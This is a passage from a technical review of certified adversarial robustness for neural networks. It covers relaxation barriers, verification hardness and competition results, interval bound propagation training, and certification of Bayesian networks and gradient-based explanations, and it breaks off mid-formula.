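Salman and colleagues measured how much certified accuracy a better linear relaxation could recover. They first showed that CROWN and many similar methods approximate a single problem, in which each nonlinear layer has its own convex relaxation. The best bound any such method can give comes from solving this problem exactly with the tightest relaxation of each layer. For ReLUs, that means using the full triangle and computing every l and u by linear programming. Methods that use the dual of the problem have the same limit.

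They then computed this best possible bound on a cluster of 1,000 machines, in experiments that used more than 22 years of processor time. The main comparison used an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained in three ways: ordinarily, adversarially with PGD, and with a certified method that minimises a linear relaxation bound. Its other columns give the results of a fast relaxation and of the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues with a limit of 3,600 seconds. Converted from error rates, the results include:

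| Training | ε | Accuracy under PGD | Certified, exact verifier | Certified, best relaxation | Certified, fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 89.94% | 86.52% | 73.59% | 64.89% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 79.63% | 51.33% | 34.30% | 24.15% |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 46.63% | 5.96% | 2.05% | 0.61% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 95.83% | 94.22% | 89.96% | 86.60% |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | 93.94% | 88.62% | 76.71% | 66.91% |
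| Adversarial | 0.1 | 84.14% | 65.63% | 38.41% | 28.66% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 86.61% | 85.55% | 82.76% | 81.68% |
| Certified | 0.2 | 66.15% | 63.67% | 62.50% | 58.33% |

For the ordinary and adversarially trained networks, the best relaxation gave a certified accuracy at most about 10 percentage points higher than the fast one did. This was still 16 points below the accuracy under PGD for the ordinary network at ε = 0.02, and about 45 points below it at the two larger radii. For the network with certified training, the gap was less than 4 points.

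At ε = 0.02, the best relaxation left 26.41% of the test images uncertified for the ordinary network. The exact verifier's results divide these images into three groups. Of all the test images, 10.16% were misclassified or had a counterexample. At least another 12.93% were proved robust by the exact verifier, so the relaxation was too loose for them. The remaining 3.32% or so were still undecided when time ran out.

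At ε = 0.05, by contrast, the network was fragile on more than half the test set. All three certified accuracies are vacuous, but 53.37% of the images were provably not robust. Only 5.96% were proved robust, and the other 40.67% were undecided at the time limit. This breakdown cannot be inferred from the fast relaxation's 0.61% alone.

In a second experiment, Salman and colleagues took ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compared the largest radius they could certify with the smallest radius at which a PGD attack succeeded. For ordinarily and adversarially trained MNIST networks, the PGD radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times the certified radius for every kind of training.

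Ten images is a small sample, and PGD missing closer adversarial examples could explain some of that gap. Tjeng and colleagues avoided the second problem by computing the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example for 100 images on small MNIST networks. The best lower bound from the relaxations they compared was less than half the true distance, so most of the gap in that experiment came from the bounds.

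The barrier applies only to methods that relax each layer separately and use no information about a ReLU's input except its two limits. It does not apply to semidefinite methods, such as the one Dathathri and colleagues used. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a relaxation can be tighter than the triangle if it also uses the fact that a ReLU's input is a weighted sum of earlier units with known limits. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents a stronger relaxation of single neurons, and its fast algorithm outperformed the best possible triangle bound. Splitting into cases also gets past the barrier, since each split removes a triangle.

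### What the hardness results imply

Salman and colleagues credit the proof that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete to Katz and colleagues (2017) and Weng and colleagues (2018). Exact verification is hard because ReLU networks can encode logic problems. One benchmark in the 2026 competition consists of such networks, built from random formulas with techniques inspired by Katz and colleagues.

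Suppose a formula has true-or-false variables, written as 1 or 0, and one of its clauses is "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". The clause is false only when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1. The unit ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) outputs 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. A network can add up one such unit per clause, so the total is zero only when the whole formula is true. To rule out fractional inputs, it can also add up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables, since this term is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. Deciding whether any input makes both totals zero is then the same as deciding whether the formula can be true, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

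A fast verifier that gave the right answer for every ReLU network would therefore solve all such formulas quickly, and most computer scientists believe no algorithm can. If they are right, every fast and sound method fails to certify some robust inputs on some networks.

The theorem concerns the hardest cases in a family of networks of unlimited size, so it does not give a running time for a particular trained network. Ordinary training may or may not produce networks like these hardest cases. At a small enough radius, a network typically has no unstable ReLUs around an image, so it is linear there and a formula gives the exact answer. The theorem is also not evidence for or against the robustness of an uncertified image.

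Despite the theorem, verifiers have improved a lot on one set of networks. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, each with 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs. Some properties took days, and some runs never finished. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 three verifiers settled all 186 problems on these networks within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The property held in 139 of them, but SuperSimple, a baseline that runs PGD and then CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, proved only 54 of those.

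### Networks that exact verifiers can certify

Ordinarily trained networks can sometimes be certified. Salman and colleagues certified 86.52% for theirs at ε = 0.02, about 5 of the 255 brightness steps. That is a useful guarantee, though the network has only 200 hidden units and the radius is small.

With adversarial training, the exact verifier certified 88.62% of the images at ε = 0.05, compared with 5.96% for the ordinary network of the same size. Part of the explanation, according to De Palma and colleagues, is that training against multi-step attacks makes a network more nearly linear around its inputs, which tightens the bounds. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the loss computed from interval bounds fell as the number of attack steps in training rose, although the training loss included no term for tight bounds.

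For the adversarially trained network with 400 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier settled every test image at ε = 0.1 within its limit of 1,200 seconds and found a true robust accuracy of 90.26%. PGD had given an upper bound of 90.97%, and the best earlier certified accuracy was 84.59%. Salman and colleagues used the same verifier at the same radius on their adversarially trained network, which had half as many hidden units, but it left about 18% of the images undecided after an hour each. The type of training and the size of the network are evidently not enough to predict whether verification will succeed.

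Verifiers have improved since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 8 teams, and the 2026 results list 13 tools. In both years, the best tools combined linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The organisers recorded one wrong result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth.

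These solve rates differ from certified accuracies because the problems come from many applications and their proposers often choose difficult ones. In the CIFAR-100 benchmark, for instance, the proposers removed every image that plain CROWN could certify.

One benchmark includes ordinarily trained image classifiers. Its fully connected networks have seven hidden layers of 250 units and were trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or a set of house-number photographs, by ordinary training or one of two certified methods. With an average time limit of 30 seconds, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 127 of the 180 problems, proved robustness for 25 and left 28 undecided. SuperSimple, without splitting, found 126 counterexamples and 21 proofs. Most of these problems therefore could not be certified by any method, and splitting added little. The published totals combine the three training methods, so they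 don't separate out the ordinary networks' results and cannot replace the percentages that Salman and colleagues measured in 2019.

Time limits still matter for larger networks, including those trained for certification. Before the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for two convolutional networks at ε = 2/255. The standard network had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, and 6.58% of the images timed out. A wider version had a certified accuracy of 60.28%, and 14.33% timed out. If all the images that timed out were robust, the true robust accuracies would be 72.62% and 74.61%, so the wider network could be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

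## What Gowal et al. found when they trained on the bound

If a network cannot be certified, one can either compute a tighter bound for the same weights or train a new network that is easier to certify. *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, the 2019 conference version of the 2018 paper by Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, reviews several groups' attempts at the second approach by late 2018. Xiao and colleagues added a penalty on unstable ReLUs to the training loss, so that an exact verifier would have fewer cases to check. The other groups included a bound in the loss. Raghunathan and colleagues used their semidefinite bound. Wong and Kolter used the dual of a linear relaxation. Every feasible solution of the dual gives a valid bound, so they could fix one solution in advance instead of solving a linear program for every image. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev passed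 geometric shapes through the network, including boxes, which amounts to IBP, and zonotopes, which are tighter.

IBP training already existed. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) credits Mirman and colleagues with showing that the box version could handle much larger networks than other methods of the time. But most earlier results seemed to indicate that better certificates required tighter bounds, even though linear relaxations can make training hundreds of times slower. Gowal and colleagues argued that they did not, having found that with a suitable loss and a gradual schedule, a network could adapt to the loose bound until it was no longer loose. The figures below are from 2018 and 2019, and later methods have improved on many of them.

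### The loss

The loss combines the network's actual logits with the worst-case logits from IBP:

L = κ · ℓ(actual logits, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(worst-case logits, y)

The weight κ lies between 0 and 1, and ℓ is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Written in terms of the margins M_j, the cross-entropy is

ℓ = ln(1 + the sum of e^(−M_j) over all rival classes j).

A larger margin always gives a smaller loss, so replacing each margin with a lower bound gives an upper bound on the loss at every permitted input, which PGD cannot provide. If this upper bound is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the image is also certified, because the exponentials then add up to less than 1 and every margin must be positive.

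In the earlier example with two inputs, the margin at the original input was 0.8, the true worst margin was 0.5 and IBP's lower bound was 0.2. The corresponding losses are 0.37, 0.47 and 0.60. Adversarial training could use a loss of at most 0.47 for this input, whereas IBP training with κ = 1/2 would use the average of 0.37 and 0.60, which is about 0.48. The IBP term can fall because the true worst margin rises or because the bound moves closer to it, but only the first change lowers an attack-based loss.

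IBP adds little time to training. For a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per pass through the training data with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training using seven PGD steps, and two minutes with Wong and colleagues' extension of Wong and Kolter's method. They could therefore train larger networks and do more tuning.

### The schedule

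Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, so the loss is the ordinary one. After a warm-up period, κ falls steadily to its final value while ε rises to the training radius. On MNIST, the warm-up took 2,000 of the 60,000 training steps and this transition took 10,000. On CIFAR-10, the transition took 50,000 of 100,000 steps.

Gowal and colleagues recommend a final κ of 1/2 in the main text, but they report in the appendix that they tried both 0 and 1/2 and kept whichever gave the better result.

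The training radius can be larger than the radius at which the network has to be robust. Gowal et al. made it 10% larger for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. On MNIST, they trained networks at ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and tested them over a range of radii. The best results at a test radius of 0.1 came from training at 0.2, and the best at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 came from training at 0.4. They chose the training radius using the same error rates they report, so those rates are probably slightly optimistic.

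### What each part contributes

To measure the contribution of each part, Gowal and colleagues retrained their MNIST networks at ε = 0.4 with some parts left out. They compared cross-entropy with the softplus loss of earlier work, which penalises each margin separately, and they tried both losses with and without merging the last layer with the margin. These are the median verified errors over ten runs, computed from interval bounds:

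| Network | Softplus | Softplus, merged | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30.09% | 26.21% | 25.67% | 24.94% |
| Medium | 20.24% | 19.96% | 18.10% | 18.02% |
| Large | 18.32% | 18.03% | 16.39% | 16.33% |

Cross-entropy helped at every network size. With it, merging made so little difference that the ranges of the ten runs largely overlapped. Network size mattered more than either choice. Gowal and colleagues also found that most first-layer filter weights in their IBP-trained networks were close to zero, and concluded that IBP strongly limits what a network of a given size can compute.

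All the runs in the table used the schedule for ε. Without it, no network exceeded 11.35% accuracy. That is exactly the share of ones in the MNIST test set, so these networks had probably become constant classifiers. When the bounds are very wide, setting the last-layer weights to zero is an easy way to reduce the IBP term, because it shrinks the output intervals to zero width.

The table leaves out κ, but Zhang and colleagues later varied it in their own IBP runs. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, lowering κ from 1 to 1/2 gave a clean error of 49.01% and a verified error of 72.68%. Lowering it to 0 instead gave 58.43% and 70.81%, so certified accuracy rose by about two points while clean accuracy fell by more than nine. The final value of κ affected the balance between clean and verified error much more than the starting value did.

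### MNIST and the meaning of a dash

The main comparison on MNIST at ε = 0.1 gave these error rates:

| Training | Clean error | Error under PGD | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.65% | 27.72% | – |
| Adversarial, at 0.2 | 0.59% | 1.34% | – |
| Wong and colleagues' method, at 0.1 | 1.08% | 2.89% | 3.01% |
| IBP, at 0.2 | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.23% |

The true robust error lies between the values in the last two columns. For the IBP-trained network, they differ by 0.12 percentage points, or 12 of the 10,000 test images.

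A dash means that Gowal and colleagues could not verify any error bound below the trivial 100% within the time limits. The adversarially trained network may still be robust, since its true error could be anywhere from 1.34% to 100%. If it were 1.5%, this network would be both more accurate and more robust than the IBP-trained one, but nobody would have proved its robustness. Adversarial training does not always lead to a dash, since Tjeng and colleagues had certified most images for a different adversarially trained MNIST network at this radius.

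For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, the published table lists a verified error of 100% instead of a dash. PGD changed the network's answer on every test image the network had classified correctly, so its true error under perturbations of this size is also 100%.

In their summary, Gowal and colleagues compare their verified error of 2.23% with the previous best of 3.67%, from Wong and colleagues. Some of that improvement comes from the verifier. The 3.67% did not come from an exact solver. When Gowal and colleagues retrained a network with Wong and colleagues' method and verified it with their own sequence of solvers, the error was 3.01%. Interval bounds alone gave 2.92% for the IBP-trained network. That network was also larger, because they could not run Wong and colleagues' method on their largest design.

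At larger radii, IBP's advantage was too big for such details to explain. At ε = 0.3, the method of Wong and colleagues gave a clean error of 13.52% and a verified error of 26.92%, compared with 1.66% and 8.05% for IBP. The ordinary network's error under PGD at this radius was 99.63%. The adversarially trained network's was 3.73%, again with a dash in place of a verified error.

### How tight the bounds became

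Because a network trained on one bound can look almost unprotected under another, Gowal and colleagues computed their main verified errors with the exact solver and fallback relaxation described earlier. Comparing these results with interval bounds on the same IBP-trained networks shows how many provably robust images IBP misses:

| Test set and ε | Verified error, IBP | Verified error, solvers | Share of provably robust images that IBP missed |
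|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% | 0.7% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 4.53% | 4.48% | 0.1% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% | 0.2% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.88% | 0.2% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 39.35% | 37.60% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% | 1.5% |

On MNIST at 0.3, the solvers proved 9,195 images robust, and interval bounds had already certified all but 16 of them. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, interval bounds missed 590 of the 5,002 images the solvers proved robust. On both datasets, interval bounds missed a larger share for the network trained at the smaller radius. One likely reason is that loose bounds add less to the loss when the training radius is small, so training does less to tighten them.

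These figures measure only how often each method proves that the worst margin is positive. An interval bound of 0.1 certifies an image whose true worst margin is 5, so two methods can certify the same images and still compute very different bounds on the margin. No sound method can certify an image that has an adversarial example. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PGD found errors on 65.23% of the images, so the methods could differ on only about a third of them.

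Gowal and colleagues looked at the size of the intervals directly in a much smaller experiment. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 100 units to classify 13 points in a square. During training, they sampled many permitted inputs around one of the points and compared the resulting logits with the box formed by the interval bounds. At the start, the box was much larger than the region of sampled logits. It fit the region visibly more closely after 200 steps, and more closely still after 800.

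IBP can even give tighter bounds than linear relaxations on networks trained with it. Zhang and colleagues trained a small convolutional MNIST network with IBP at ε = 0.3. Its verified error was 10.68% with interval bounds, 65.26% with CROWN and 97.77% with the bound of Wong and colleagues. CROWN usually gives much tighter bounds than IBP, but its lower line for an unstable ReLU can have a positive slope and so fall below zero, whereas IBP's lower bound on a ReLU's output is never negative. The bound of Wong and colleagues gave a vacuous certified accuracy of 2.23%, although interval bounds certified almost 90% of the images on the same network.

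### The CIFAR-10 figures and later reruns

CIFAR-10 was much harder than MNIST. The original figures, again as error rates, were:

| Training | ε | Clean error | Error under PGD | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2/255 | 16.66% | 87.24% | – |
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 15.54% | 42.01% | – |
| Wong and colleagues' method | 2/255 | 36.01% | 45.11% | 49.96% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 29.84% | 45.09% | 49.98% |
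| Ordinary | 8/255 | 16.66% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 20.33% | 75.95% | – |
| Wong and colleagues' method | 8/255 | 71.03% | 78.14% | 79.21% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% |

At the smaller radius, IBP had no advantage in verified error, since Wong and colleagues had themselves reported a better result of 46.11%. IBP also achieved its best result only with the largest network. Its verified error was 56.43% with the small network and 54.78% with the medium one. Gowal and colleagues accept that the method of Wong and colleagues works better when the radius is small.

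At 8/255, the IBP-trained network had a lower error under PGD than the adversarially trained network, though Gowal and colleagues note that this holds only for the network sizes they tried. Mądry and colleagues had reached an error of 52.96% with another network under a weaker attack of 20 steps without restarts. The IBP-trained network's error under the same attack was 60.1%.

A more serious problem is that the verified error of 67.96% needed an additional adversarial training loss, based on PGD, that is missing from the published loss. Zhang and colleagues, whose co-authors include Gowal and his colleague Robert Stanforth, report this from direct communication with the original team. With the published loss alone, the verified error was 73.52% from interval bounds and 72.91% from the solvers, so the certified accuracy falls from about 32% to about 27%.

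The correction also shrinks IBP's improvement over the 73.33% verified error that Dvijotham and colleagues had previously reported, from more than five points to less than half a point. Their result used a slightly smaller radius of 7.65/255 and no exact solver. IBP still beats the 78.22% that Wong and colleagues reported. The finding about tightness also holds, because interval bounds and the solvers still differ by only 0.61 points.

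Zhang and colleagues also reran IBP from the same code, using a smaller batch size on CIFAR-10 and reducing the learning rate later. With a final κ of 1/2, this improved the verified error at 8/255 from 73.52% to 72.68%. At 2/255, the same setting gave a verified error of 58.48%, worse than the original 55.88%, and the clean error rose from 29.84% to 33.77%. Other κ settings lowered the verified error to about 55.2% but raised the clean error to around 39%. On MNIST, their results closely matched the published ones, with 8.47% at ε = 0.3 compared with 8.21%. Because the team overlaps with the original one and used its code, these reruns are weaker evidence than an independent replication.

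Gowal and colleagues trained their large MNIST network ten times and called IBP training stable, but Zhang and colleagues trained many designs with shorter schedules and found that IBP could be sensitive to the network and settings. Among eight medium-sized CIFAR-10 networks trained at 8/255 with a final κ of 1/2, the median verified error was 75.59%, but the worst was 97.93%, which is vacuous. Both findings can be true, since repeated runs of one well-tuned design are weak evidence of how other designs will behave.

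### Downscaled ImageNet

The largest experiment used ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with all 1,000 classes. The network had 1.8 million hidden units, almost eight times as many as the largest CIFAR-10 network. The verified errors at ε = 1/255 come from interval bounds alone:

| Training | Clean error | Error under PGD | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.84% | 100.00% | – |
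| Adversarial | 51.52% | 70.03% | – |
| IBP | 84.04% | 90.88% | 93.87% |
| Constant classifier | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The result for IBP is weak but not vacuous. The IBP-trained network classified 1,596 of 10,000 validation images correctly. Of those, 912 withstood PGD and 613 were certified robust. A constant classifier would be correct and provably robust on 10 images. The radius is also the smallest useful one for an ordinary image file, allowing each pixel to change by one brightness step.

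With 1,000 classes, a classifier can beat the constant baseline even with very low accuracy. A classifier that was correct and provably robust on every image from 62 classes, and wrong on every image from the other 938, would have a slightly higher certified accuracy than this network. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that their results are poor compared with the 16.1% clean error that larger ordinary networks had reached on ImageNet. They claim only that no earlier work had formally demonstrated any robustness on ImageNet.

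The adversarially trained network classified 29.97% of the images correctly under PGD, nearly twice the share that the IBP-trained network classified correctly with no attack. Someone worried about known attacks would choose the adversarially trained network. Choosing the IBP-trained network makes sense only if having a proof for about 6% of the images is worth getting wrong answers on 84% of all the images.

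## What Wicker et al. found for Bayesian networks and for explanations

Gowal and colleagues certified the class predictions of networks with one fixed set of weights. Matthew Wicker and two different groups of collaborators later applied the same interval bounds to the averaged predictions of Bayesian networks and to the explanations that accompany a prediction. In both settings, ordinarily trained networks again looked robust to attacks but had few or no certificates at the radii tested.

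### Bayesian networks and the robust likelihood

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. Training starts from a prior distribution p(w), chosen without reference to the data, and updates it by Bayes' theorem to a posterior distribution:

p(w | data) ∝ p(data | w) · p(w).

The factor p(data | w) is the likelihood, which is the product, over all training examples, of the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the correct label. To classify an image, one draws N sets of weights from the posterior, runs the N networks, averages their class probabilities, and picks the class with the highest average.

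If the sampled networks disagree about an image, their average prediction spreads over several classes, which can serve as a warning. Averaging has also been proved to protect against adversarial examples, but only under idealised conditions. Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a realistic network, and attacks easily fool Bayesian networks trained with practical approximations. Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, changed the likelihood so that the posterior gives more probability to weights with provable robustness.

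Wicker et al. treat the perturbation radius as random. In their main experiments, it is 0 with probability λ and a fixed value η otherwise. The probability of the correct label then becomes the "robust likelihood".

λp + (1 − λ)p_worst,

where p is the true class's probability on the unaltered image and p_worst is its lowest probability anywhere within η of that image.

Computing p_worst exactly is as hard as exact verification, so Wicker and colleagues replace it with a lower bound from IBP. This bound is the true class's probability computed from the worst-case logit vector described earlier. PGD could also estimate p_worst, but it would give only an upper bound.

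The change affects only the loss, so it works with most ways of approximating a posterior, and Wicker et al. tried five. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves through the space of weights and, if run for long enough, draws samples from the true posterior. Bayes by Backprop, NoisyAdam and VOGN fit a normal distribution to the posterior by optimisation. SWAG fits one to the successive weights that gradient descent produces.

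### Certifying an average

A certificate for a Bayesian network has to cover the prediction averaged over N sampled networks. For each sampled network, IBP gives a lower bound on the true class's probability and an upper bound on every other class's. Averaging these bounds over the N networks gives bounds on the averaged probabilities. If the true class's averaged lower bound exceeds every other class's averaged upper bound, no permitted change to the image can change the predicted class.

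Suppose there are two classes and three sampled networks, whose lower bounds on the true class's probability are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. These bounds average 0.67, so the other class's average probability is at most 0.33. The image is therefore certified, even though the third network's bound alone would not be enough to certify it.

Averaging also adds a new source of looseness. The input that is worst for one network may be harmless to another, but the bound is computed as if every network received its own worst input at once. IBP is loose within a single network for the same reason, because it ignores how values depend on one another.

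### Zero certificates and 75%

On MNIST, Wicker and colleagues trained Bayesian networks with one hidden layer of 512 units and tested them at ε = 0.1. They used λ = 0.25 and, like Gowal and colleagues, raised η gradually during training. They computed certificates from linear relaxations as well as from intervals, to avoid judging the networks only by the bound they had trained on.

After ordinary training, all five methods gave similar clean accuracy but very different accuracy under PGD. The methods that approximated the true posterior more closely resisted the attack better, but certified accuracy was zero for all five. Training with PGD to estimate p_worst produced networks that withstood PGD on about 80% of the test images, but their certified accuracy was still zero. Training with IBP gave similar clean accuracy and resistance to PGD, and it raised certified accuracy to as much as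 75%, which SWAG reached.

The true robust accuracy of the PGD-trained networks could therefore be anywhere from 0 to about 80%. Tjeng and colleagues' exact results for an adversarially trained network of comparable size suggest that it was not close to zero, but Wicker and colleagues did not run an exact verifier. The standard exact methods would not apply directly, because the verifier would have to handle all the sampled networks together and the average of their class probabilities is not piecewise linear.

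Results on FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing, were similar, with certified accuracy of up to 73% at ε = 0.1 after IBP training. The one exception was that, with linear relaxations, training on PGD examples raised certified accuracy much more than it had on MNIST. Wicker and colleagues suggest that the less accurate networks on this dataset may also have been easier to attack, so that PGD found stronger examples to train on.

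On CIFAR-10, Wicker et al. tested a small convolutional network at ε = 1/255. Certified accuracy was close to zero after ordinary and PGD training and reached about 50% after IBP training, with clean accuracy around 60%. They call this result comparable to the state of the art for networks with fixed weights. But Gowal and colleagues had already certified about half of the CIFAR-10 test images at twice that radius. The MNIST result is also well below the roughly 97% that Gowal and colleagues certified at ε = 0.1, though they used larger, convolutional networks.

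A separate experiment measured the largest radius at which linear relaxations could certify each image. IBP training roughly doubled the average radius relative to ordinary training, while PGD training barely changed it. The average for ordinary training must therefore have been above zero, so those networks did have certificates at small radii. Their certified accuracy of zero was specific to ε = 0.1 on MNIST and ε = 1/255 on CIFAR-10.

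### How strongly each loss penalises a vacuous bound

The robust likelihood leads to a different loss from the one Gowal and colleagues used. If p_worst now stands for the IBP lower bound, the two losses for one image are

Wicker and colleagues: −ln(λp + (1 − λ)p_worst)

Gowal and colleagues: −κ ln p − (1 − κ) ln p_worst

One is the negative logarithm of the weighted average of p and p_worst, and the other is the weighted average of their negative logarithms. With equal weights, the first is never larger than the second, and they are equal only when p = p_worst. For p = 0.99 and p_worst = 0.01, the first is about 0.69 and the second about 2.31.

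The gap between the two losses widens as the bound gets worse. As p_worst approaches zero, the loss of Gowal and colleagues grows indefinitely, but the other loss cannot exceed −ln(λp). For p = 0.99, this limit is 0.70 with λ = 1/2 and 1.40 with the λ = 0.25 used in the experiments.

What drives training is the slope of the loss, meaning how much it would fall if the worst-case margin from IBP rose by one unit. With two classes, p = 0.99 and equal weights, the values are:

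| Worst margin from IBP | p_worst | Loss, Wicker | Slope, Wicker | Loss, Gowal | Slope, Gowal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.095 | 1.07 | 0.44 |
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.70 | 0.0067 | 2.51 | 0.50 |
| −10 | 0.000045 | 0.70 | 0.000046 | 5.01 | 0.50 |

Under the loss of Gowal and colleagues, the gradient towards a tighter bound is as strong for a very loose bound as for a moderately loose one. Under the robust likelihood, this gradient nearly vanishes once the bound is far from certifying the image. If the network is confident and correct but its bound is that loose, the loss includes only a modest fixed penalty, and training hardly changes the network. Raising η gradually should help, because at first p_worst is close to p and the gradient is still substantial.

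A bounded penalty also keeps images that the network could never certify from dominating the loss. Under the other loss, a few very wide intervals can outweigh everything else in a batch.

In the experiments, lowering the weight λ from 0.75 to 0.25 raised certified accuracy by about 50 percentage points for Bayes by Backprop on MNIST. That fits the arithmetic, since a lower λ raises the ceiling and steepens the slope, but giving more weight to the worst case would probably help under either loss. Wicker and colleagues did not train the same networks with both losses, so we can't tell from their results how much the weaker penalty hurt.

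### Certificates for the whole posterior

The 2021 certificates apply to a particular set of sampled weights. Wicker and colleagues note that if the software draws new weights for every prediction, one must add a statistical argument and accept a confidence level instead of a proof. Later work has mostly tried to remove this restriction.

Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, put a box around each sampled set of weights and propagate it through the network together with the box of permitted inputs. They multiply each result by the posterior probability of its box of weights. The bounds hold for the whole posterior with certainty, but the intervals on the weights make them looser, increasingly so as the network grows.

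In one test, Wicker et al. used 40 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn when another approaches. They divided the possible encounters into 1.8 million boxes. For 74% of the boxes, they proved that a network drawn from the posterior would give the right advice throughout the box with a probability above 98%. For about 21%, they proved that this probability was below 5%, and about 6% remained undecided. The bounds were informative for both safe and unsafe boxes because the networks have only four inputs. Wicker et al. mention the robust likelihood only as a possible remedy for the unsafe cases.

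Colour photographs of two kinds of traffic sign, with 2,352 input values each, were much harder. Without the robust likelihood, the network's accuracy was 98%, but Wicker et al. certified none of the images they tested. With it, accuracy fell to 72%, and they certified 53.8% of 250 test images at ε = 2/255. They describe such guarantees as non-trivial, but always predicting the more common of two classes gives at least 50% accuracy, so 53.8% is at most 3.8 percentage points above that baseline and may be below it.

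In *BNN-DP*, Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023) also cover the whole posterior, and they describe the 2021 approach as statistical and without formal guarantees. Their method works backwards from the output and averages over the weights of one layer at a time, which avoids assuming the worst combination of weights in every layer. They compare it with an earlier method that ignores weights more than a few standard deviations from their mean. A cut-off of three standard deviations keeps 99.7% of a single weight's distribution, but in a network with two hidden layers of 48 units, only 0.1% of the posterior has every weight inside the cut-off.

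Adams and colleagues trained their networks with NoisyAdam and VOGN, among other methods, and report the average radius they could certify. On MNIST it was 0.0131 for a single hidden layer of 512 units, a little over three brightness steps, and 0.0032 for three layers of 64. For two small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 it was about 0.0001, a few hundredths of one brightness step. These certificates were more rigorous than earlier ones, but they would be of little use at such small radii.

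Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) return to sampling in *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*. They draw random inputs as well as random weights and bound the average outcome in the worst few per cent of cases. Their guarantee holds with a stated confidence and depends on how the perturbations are distributed, so it does not rule out a rare harmful input that an attacker could search for.

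### Intervals for an explanation

An explanation of an image classifier's answer is often a map of the pixels that influenced it. Many such maps start from the input gradient, the rate at which the output or the loss changes as each pixel changes. Attackers can alter an image imperceptibly so that the map highlights irrelevant pixels, or alter the network's weights to corrupt its maps without changing its accuracy. In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022, published at ICLR 2023), Wicker, Heo and colleagues bound how much the input gradient can change.

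The method runs IBP forwards to find an interval for the input of every ReLU. It then runs the chain rule backwards, from the output to the pixels, using intervals instead of numbers. A ReLU that is always on has a slope of 1, one that is always off has a slope of 0, and an unstable one has a slope between 0 and 1.

The earlier network with two inputs shows how this works. Its margin was ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂), with x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. The first ReLU is always on and the second is unstable, so if s is the slope of the second, the gradient is

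with respect to x₁: 2 − s, which lies between 1 and 2;

with respect to x₂: −1 + 3s, which lies between −1 and 2.

IBP certified this prediction, but the explanation is not stable. At the original input the second ReLU is off, so a small increase in x₂ lowers the margin. At x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.1 that ReLU is on, and a small increase in x₂ raises the margin.

Given an interval for each pixel's gradient, one can check whether any explanation inside the resulting box comes too close to the map an attacker wants, or strays too far from the original map. If none does, the explanation has a certificate. For attacks on the weights, the method gives each weight an interval as well. Multiplying a weight with centre a and radius r by a value with centre b and radius s gives an interval with centre ab and radius

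|a|s + r|b| + rs.

For a weight of 2 ± 0.05 and an input of 0.5 ± 0.1, this gives 0.77 to 1.23, slightly wider than the exact range of 0.78 to 1.23. The whole calculation takes about as much compute as four ordinary runs of the network.

Training adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

loss + αD,

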